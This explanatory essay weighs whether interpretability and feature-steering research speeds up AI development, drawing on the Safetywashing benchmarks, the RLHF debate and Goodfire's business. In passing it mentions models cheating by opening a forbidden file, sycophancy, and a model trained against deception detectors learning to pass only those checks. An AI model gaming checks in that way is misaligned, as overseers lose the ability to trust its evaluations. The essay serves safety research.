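The documented purchases in sensitive fields are for detection and explanation. Rakuten bought a privacy filter. Deng told Latent Space that medical users have trouble deploying models because someone who uses a model to predict rare diseases will probably want to know why it made a prediction. Bissell said a genomics model, for example, might rely on a patient's ancestry instead of the relevant biology. Goodfire works with the Mayo Clinic. It also identified a new class of possible biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a model built by the startup Prima Mente. In May 2026 it announced a SOC 2 Type II certification, an independent audit of security practices that large companies often require from their suppliers. These examples suggest that cautious buyers will pay to understand a model, which might eventually lead them to pay for editing it.

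Regulation could increase that demand. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent, though most of those duties have not yet taken effect. But the Act does not require interpretability methods, and a company may be able to comply through documentation, testing and human oversight.

Steering has better prospects where people can't easily say what they want in words. Deng said Goodfire was looking for partners who build video models, robots and simulated worlds, which lack a clean natural-language interface. In May 2025 the company had released Paint with Ember, which let users choose where things appear in a picture by placing concepts on a 16-by-16 grid. Reticular, a startup that works on protein models, has used features to control how much of a predicted protein structure is exposed to water without changing the input sequence. A scientist can't ask such a model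 in English for a less exposed structure, so steering doesn't compete with an easy prompt. So far these are demonstrations, and neither company has published sales figures for them.

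## Whether better control counts as a capabilities externality

Feature steering has raised few test scores and brought in little money, but research on it could still speed up AI development. Other companies can use published methods without buying anything, and a frontier developer could use them in-house without announcing it. Whether that makes steering a capabilities externality depends partly on how broadly the term is defined.

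### A narrow meaning and a broad one

Suppose a researcher tries to improve model A on a safety metric. Model B scores better and is otherwise equally capable. Model C scores better and also has greater general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the rise in general capabilities from A to C a capabilities externality. They don't consider such a rise good or bad in itself, because a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage. They want safety to improve relative to capabilities, so they ask researchers to measure a new method's effect on both.

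On this narrow reading, the externality is a change in what a model can do. The same paper also contains a broader idea, in a questionnaire that asks people who write safety papers how their work might hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risks, meaning risks that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled it in for several existing papers, including one that described a tool for finding hidden malicious behaviour in a network. They noted that a highly reliable tool of this kind could lead militaries to trust AI more and turn it into weapons. The tool would make models easier to trust, and therefore easier to deploy, without making them smarter, which is also how steering is supposed to help sales.

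Feature steering mostly passes the narrow test, because strong steering tends to lower test scores and the largest gains in reasoning depended on an already trained reasoning model.

Instruction following is hard to classify. The questionnaire lists "executing clear instructions" and helpfulness among the goals of ordinary capabilities research, so a vector that makes a model keep to a required format more often would count as an externality, even though the model has learned nothing new. By this standard, almost any improvement in control counts, including a better system prompt. The list also treats as a capabilities goal something that safety requires, since an operator who tells a model to stop needs it to follow that instruction.

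On the broad reading, a method counts as a capabilities externality if it brings more money into AI development or speeds it up, whether or not any model's abilities change. This reading is closer to what worries most critics, but these effects are much harder to measure, because measuring them requires estimating what would have happened without the method.

### Testing for correlation with general ability

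Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a statistical version of the narrow test. Their title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. To find out which safety benchmarks allow this, they compared scores across 26 chat models:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 capabilities benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and put all the benchmarks on a common scale.
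2. They calculated the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and a model's position along it is its capabilities score.
3. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed (Spearman's correlation). Identical rankings give 100% and reversed rankings give −100%. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the last two swap places, the correlation is 90%.

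Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in a conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% |
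| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safety training | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social bias | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues did not cover interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks, and their test applies to benchmarks, not directly to methods such as steering. It can still help to classify uses of steering, which differ depending on the feature. A company that steers a chatbot towards answers users prefer is pursuing a goal that closely tracks general capability. A company that steers against sycophancy or social bias is addressing problems that did not improve with capability in the models they studied. The two features that lowered bias scores in Anthropic's 2024 study belong in this second group.

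The researchers also recommend that safety work concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve by themselves. Control through prompts may not be one of those problems. On AxBench, prompting did much better on the larger of the two models, while simple steering methods did not. Two models are far too few to establish a correlation. But if prompting keeps improving with scale, developers will get better control without steering research, and steering will have less to add. That would weaken both the safety argument for using steering in ordinary products and the fear that steering accelerates capabilities.

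### The case that it counts

The argument that steering speeds up AI development has three premises: better control removes obstacles to deployment, deployment pays for larger models, and published methods reach every developer.

Amodei, the head of a frontier company, provides some support for the first premise in a 2025 essay on interpretability. He gives the example of assessments where the law requires decisions to be explainable, which is a problem for a model whose workings nobody understands. If interpretability solved that problem, companies could sell models for work they can't be used for now. However, steering changes a model's answers without explaining them, so the premise is plausible for interpretability as a whole but much weaker for feature steering.

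Steering could also lead companies to deploy models sooner without improving control. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the objection that safety work gives people a false sense of security, which leads them to release models too early. They answer that many companies had no credible safety effort that could falsely reassure them, but they expect the danger to grow. A control labelled "refuse harmful requests" could easily give a false sense of security to a customer who doesn't know how unreliable feature labels are.

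The second premise is hard to dispute for the industry as a whole. In 2023, Anthropic expected the computation used to train the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years, and developers need money to pay for it. The premise is less certain for any particular product, because extra revenue speeds up frontier development only if it reaches a company that trains frontier models or persuades investors to give such a company more money. Goodfire's sales of steering on Llama, for example, earned Meta nothing.

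The third premise is partly true. Templeton and colleagues published their method in detail, and Goodfire released its autoencoders, so developers with no interest in safety can use both. However, the features work only on the model they came from.

All three premises have to hold for the same piece of work. Somebody would have to use steering to enable a deployment that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and the proceeds would have to reach a frontier developer. No publicly known product meets these conditions. However, a frontier company could be using steering internally without disclosing it, and any proceeds would then go directly to that company.

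### The case that it does not

The simplest reply is that prompting usually works better than steering, so steering adds little to a model's usefulness and gives customers no new reason to buy the model.

The money involved is also small compared with total investment in AI. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 post about human-feedback training, guessed that this total was between $200 billion and $500 billion a year. Goodfire's total funding of about $207 million is roughly a tenth of a percent of the lower figure, and only part of it was for steering. This comparison leaves out any effect Goodfire's methods have on other companies' sales, but there is little sign of one so far.

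Defenders of steering also point out that safety requires control. Developers need a way to stop a model from deceiving its users, and interpretability might provide one that doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves recommend research on transparency, partly because it could help uncover deception.

This reply shows only that an externality might be worth accepting, and judging that also requires an estimate of the benefit. For now, the claim that feature steering works as a safety tool is about as unproven as the claim that it accelerates AI. There is a stronger case for monitoring with probes, which is also the part of interpretability that has found paying customers.

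### The dispute over human feedback

Safety researchers have already argued over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, counts as a capabilities externality. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended his decision to do so in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

Christiano thought the work was valuable for two main reasons. Researchers can study the harder problems of alignment more productively once somebody has built the basic solution and observed how it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also use the same technical ingredients.

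Critics objected that RLHF made AI systems more useful and profitable, and so hastened dangerous capabilities. Christiano answered that RLHF was not very important commercially at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Other developers, he said, would have adopted RLHF once it mattered to their business. He expected safety researchers to contribute only a small part of total progress, since there are few of them and most are not trying to speed it up.

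Oliver Habryka, one of the critics, found this hard to accept so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He argued that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as about $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. When the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

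According to Christiano, ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and the underlying model had improved since GPT-3. He thought a version trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

Two pieces of evidence came up, but neither settled the matter:

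- OpenAI had released one model trained on highly rated answers without reinforcement learning, and a successor trained with it. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Others pointed out that the two models might also differ in their training data.
- Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved so badly in early 2023 that Habryka called it "economically unviable". Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, which would make it a natural experiment. Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

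Christiano and Habryka differed less in their estimates than in their conclusions. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have increased AI investment by $10 billion, or 2% to 5% of the total, and calculated that this could bring forward artificial general intelligence by one or two weeks. Habryka thought eight to sixteen weeks more likely, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building such systems and to draw more companies into the race. Christiano also made what he called a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, or a few days.

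The same rates give a sense of scale for steering. Goodfire's $207 million is about 2% of $10 billion. If all of it had gone into frontier development, it would have brought advanced AI forward by about 4 to 7 hours at Christiano's rate and by one to two days at Habryka's. Most of it went elsewhere, and total investment has grown since 2023, so the same sum now buys a smaller share of progress. An indirect effect on other companies could be larger, as ChatGPT's was.

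One of the sharper objections to Christiano's defence was that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work did no good as well as no harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently matters a great deal and is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. Safety researchers could use the extra time to start on the next problem. He admitted that the follow-up work he had hoped for did not succeed on models as small as GPT-3, so researchers might have lost little by waiting. He considered this the most compelling argument against the value of his work.

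The objection to RLHF is stronger than the corresponding objection to steering. Imitation training, the nearest alternative to RLHF, was at best about as good, and ChatGPT, which used RLHF, became enormously popular. Steering usually works less well than prompting, its nearest alternative, and the best-known steering product shut down. Most participants would presumably agree with this comparison, whatever their view of ChatGPT.

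### Whether to publish interpretability research

Interpretability might also speed up AI without anyone selling control, because people who understand how a network works may be able to build a better one. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, describes three ways this could happen. A finding might improve models directly, inspire capabilities researchers to try something new, or give them tools that make their ordinary work faster.

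They knew of no case of the first kind and two of the second. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had studied induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Two papers on new model designs cited this research as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed that it was. One of the designs was H3, the subject of *Interpretability externalities case study*. Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post partly because safety researchers were concerned about H3. But in the discussion of the case study, Chan thought that H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks have turned out to matter less than using more computation, with a few exceptions such as attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer carry information between tokens.

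Looser analysis may have contributed more to capabilities. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, published by Stanford, credits sustained study of attention mechanisms with many fundamental improvements to models. It presents this as a success for interpretability and calls for more methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. Someone worried about externalities could cite the same history as a warning. However, much of the analysis was informal and did not use the structured techniques behind feature steering.

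Steering belongs mostly to the third way, tools that speed up ordinary work. Hobbhahn and Chan give the example of a developer who can tell whether a model has learned a concept and so needs fewer attempts to fine-tune it. Goodfire now sells something close to this with Silico. Hobbhahn and Chan also warn that interpretability's usefulness for capabilities is probably proportional to its usefulness for safety, so its poor record on capabilities may only mean that the tools are not yet good enough for either purpose.

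They recommend deciding case by case and being cautious by default, since nobody can take back a publication. A researcher whose finding could greatly improve models should first show it only to a few trusted people. Work with little such potential can go on a public forum, to a preprint server or to a conference. They consider probes and additional examples of known phenomena fairly safe to publish, and fundamental insights riskier. By this standard, a paper that steers with one more labelled feature carries very little risk. A general solution to superposition would carry more, since it might lead to more efficient models.

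The researchers whose opinions they collected disagreed widely:

- Neel Nanda wanted to publish good work and go "full steam ahead", because the field still has so much to learn. He singled out human-feedback training with help from interpretability as something that could easily improve both capabilities and alignment, and thought it important to practise.
- Stephen Casper noted that making a model more interpretable usually makes it less capable. He also suggested that if work is too risky to publish, it may be better not to do it.
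- Nate Soares would ideally have a large community that shares its results internally, keeps them from everyone else, and promises not to use them to advance capabilities.

A commenter on the post thought researchers in any field should hold back a result they strongly suspect will advance capabilities, and saw no reason to single out interpretability.

By 2026, researchers were publishing the kind of work Nanda had described. In its work on hallucinations and cheating, Goodfire uses a model's internal signals to decide what training rewards, and it has described its methods openly. Hobbhahn and Chan had already warned that a model trained against tools for detecting deception might learn to pass only those particular checks, which they called leaking the alignment test set. This would harm safety even if the model became no more capable.

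### Anthropic's stated position

Anthropic has written at unusual length about the risk that safety research speeds up AI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three kinds:

| Kind of research | Aim | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | Make models better at any sort of task | More efficient models, better reinforcement learning |
| Alignment capabilities | Train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless | RLHF, debate |
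| Alignment science | Find out whether models are really aligned and whether the training methods work | Interpretability, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour |

Anthropic generally does not publish the first kind, because it doesn't want to speed up capabilities progress. It acknowledges that the second kind is often economically valuable. It agrees with Christiano about RLHF, arguing that later safety techniques would have been impossible without it. It adds that if alignment research makes models more valuable to people, other developers may invest more in safety.

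Interpretability is in the third group, alignment science, and Anthropic hopes to use it to do something like a code review of a model. Feature steering belongs there too when researchers change a feature to check whether its label is right, but selling the same control to a developer who wants a friendlier chatbot is closer to the second group. *Core views* does not discuss that use.

Templeton and colleagues followed this division, publishing the method but withholding details of Claude 3 Sonnet "for both safety and competitive reasons". Readers can't tell how much each reason contributed, because either one alone would have led to the same decision. Withholding these details protects Claude's design but does little to slow the spread of steering.

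Releasing Golden Gate Claude seems consistent with the policy. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it tries to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and that it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022 to use it for safety research. Golden Gate Claude demonstrated no new capability, since it was a less useful version of a mid-sized model already on sale. It probably did attract attention and talent to interpretability, which is good if the field mainly improves safety and bad if it mainly improves products.

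The investment in Goodfire is harder to judge. When Anthropic invested, Goodfire's main product was still Ember. Anthropic could defend the investment with its own argument that commercially useful alignment work encourages companies to take safety seriously. But critics worry about that same commercial appeal. If control makes models more valuable, developers have a reason to invest in safety and also to deploy more models. Anthropic recognises this trade-off but does not estimate the size of either effect. Both were probably small in this case, because Ember seems to have sold little.

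The larger disagreement is about whether a safety company should build frontier models at all. Anthropic argues that some dangers appear only in very capable models and that some safety methods work only on large ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika had rejected a similar argument a year earlier. They thought researchers could work on many neglected safety problems without advancing capabilities, and could wait for the rest of the field to build better models.

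In an online forum discussion of *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, one reader who was sympathetic to the company's reasoning worried most about whether the company would accelerate a race. The reader also reported that an Anthropic employee had described the aim as staying near the front in capabilities, but not at the very front. Critics have since accused the company of quietly abandoning that aim, because it described Claude 3 Opus and later models as advancing the frontier. Claude 3 Opus was a larger model in the same family as the one Anthropic steered in 2024.

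Frontier companies have the most to gain from better control. If Anthropic used interpretability to improve Claude's training, the benefit would go directly to a frontier model and its revenue, and outsiders might never learn of it. A public steering API with a few researchers as customers is therefore weak evidence of how large the externality could be.

### With steering and without it

Most of these arguments come down to a comparison between two situations. For any one developer, the externality in the broad sense is

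E = V(with steering) − V(without steering)

V is the value of the best control the developer can get, after subtracting the cost of computation and testing and the harm from side effects. The case without steering still includes prompts, fine-tuning and ordinary software. A developer who understands her options can always ignore steering, so for her E is never less than zero. Habryka and Christiano's dispute over RLHF involved the same comparison. They agreed that ChatGPT was valuable but disagreed about how valuable it would have been with imitation training alone.

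Benchmark scores can stand in for V in a rough calculation. On AxBench, prompting scored 1.075 on the larger Gemma model at one of the two layers tested, and steering with a labelled feature scored 0.191. The prompt is the developer's best option whether or not steering exists, so E is zero, even though the feature appears to have some value compared with doing nothing.

Format rules are one case where steering improves on prompting alone. When Heyman and Vandeputte combined a trained steering vector with the prompt, the share of instructions that Phi-3-mini followed rose from 72.5% to 89.8%. For Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 85.7% to 93.1%. The capabilities externality appears to be about 17 points on the first model and 7 on the second, minus a small loss of coherence.

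Even these figures may be too high, because a developer without steering could use a script to check whether an answer follows a format rule and ask the model to try again if it doesn't. If each attempt had the same, independent chance of success, one retry would raise Gemma's rate from 85.7% to 98.0% and Phi-3-mini's from 72.5% to 92.4%. Both are higher than steering achieved. Real failures tend to repeat, so the actual improvement would be smaller. But if retrying worked nearly this well, the main benefit of steering would be to avoid generating some answers twice. E is larger where no script can check the result and nobody can describe the goal in words, as with protein models, though that market is still very small.

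Control that developers build in during training is the most important case. In Goodfire's hallucination project, calculating rewards with probes cost about $3,818, while using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,064. Suppose that both methods would have produced an equally good model, worth B dollars to the developer, and that she has no other way to get it.

| Value of the improvement (B) | Without probes | With probes | E |
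| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 | She does not train the model | She gains $96,182 | $96,182 |
| $1,000,000 | She gains $655,936 | She gains $996,182 | $340,246 |

For a training run of this size, E can't exceed the saving of $340,246, however valuable the improvement is. It would be somewhat lower in practice because Goodfire also had to pay for the labels used to train the probes. A frontier company would train on a much larger scale and could save correspondingly more.

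The same calculation isn't yet possible for Goodfire's experiment on cheating, because the researchers did not test a fixed penalty for opening the forbidden file. The rise in honest scores would count as an externality even on the narrow reading, but if a fixed penalty had worked equally well, E would be close to zero.
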